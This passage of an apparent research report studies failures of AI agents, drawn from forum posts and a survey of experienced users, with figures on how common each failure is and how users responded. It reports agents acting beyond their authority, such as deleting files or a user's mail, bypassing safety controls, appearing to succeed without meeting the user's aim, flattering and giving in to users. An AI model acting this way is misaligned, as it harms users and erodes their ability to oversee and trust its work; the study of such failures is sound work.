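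The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight forums on AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They first sorted 120 posts about failures by hand into kinds of failure. A language model then searched increasingly large samples for kinds missing from the list, and a researcher reviewed its suggestions. This added six kinds, making 23 in seven groups. The model then labelled the whole collection and found failures in 4,367 posts. Two researchers also labelled a test sample of 95 posts. On that sample, the model was rarely wrong when it reported a failure (a precision of 0.95) but missed about a third of the failures (a recall of 0.66).

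In the largest group, 29.0 per cent of the failures, agents stopped too early, used too many resources or kept running without making progress. In another 26.8 per cent, agents did not follow instructions or an agreed plan. A third group, with 15.7 per cent, includes actions beyond an agent's authority, such as deleting files without asking. Yue's accident could go in either of the last two groups.

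The survey of 73 experienced users gave very different results about which failures are common. Each user read about five kinds of failure and said which ones they had experienced.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Users who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than is justified | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
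| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a safety or security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Appearing to succeed without meeting the user's aim | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 kinds of failure, the share on Reddit was almost unrelated to the share of users who had experienced the failure (rank correlation 0.03). People may not bother to post about an agent that flatters them, even if it does so often. The users' answers are a better guide to what experienced users encounter, but they are imprecise, since five people out of 17 is compatible with a true share of about 10 to 56 per cent. The answers also show only whether someone had ever experienced a failure, so they cannot give an error rate for the checking formula.

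Users tended to have experienced more of the failures that they rated as easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46), so the figures at the bottom of the table may be low partly because some failures went unnoticed.

Users who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious than users who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to keep delegating, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. Perhaps they had learned that they could cope with the failure. But the researchers recruited people who used agents often, so anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part.

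One participant discarded an agent's changes and redid the work by hand. This person called the failure slightly serious, was somewhat likely to delegate again, and had started inspecting the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary. Among users who had experienced a failure, however, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36 per cent of the measures they described). They tended to mention checking the work themselves after an agent had misrepresented something, and restricting its permissions after it had exceeded its authority. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions.

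These accounts describe what people did or would do, and nobody followed up to see whether the new habits lasted. Better instructions make sense after a misunderstanding, but they would not have protected Yue, because the agent lost an instruction that was already clear. If the agent had only had permission to read her mail, it could not have deleted any of it, even after losing the instruction.
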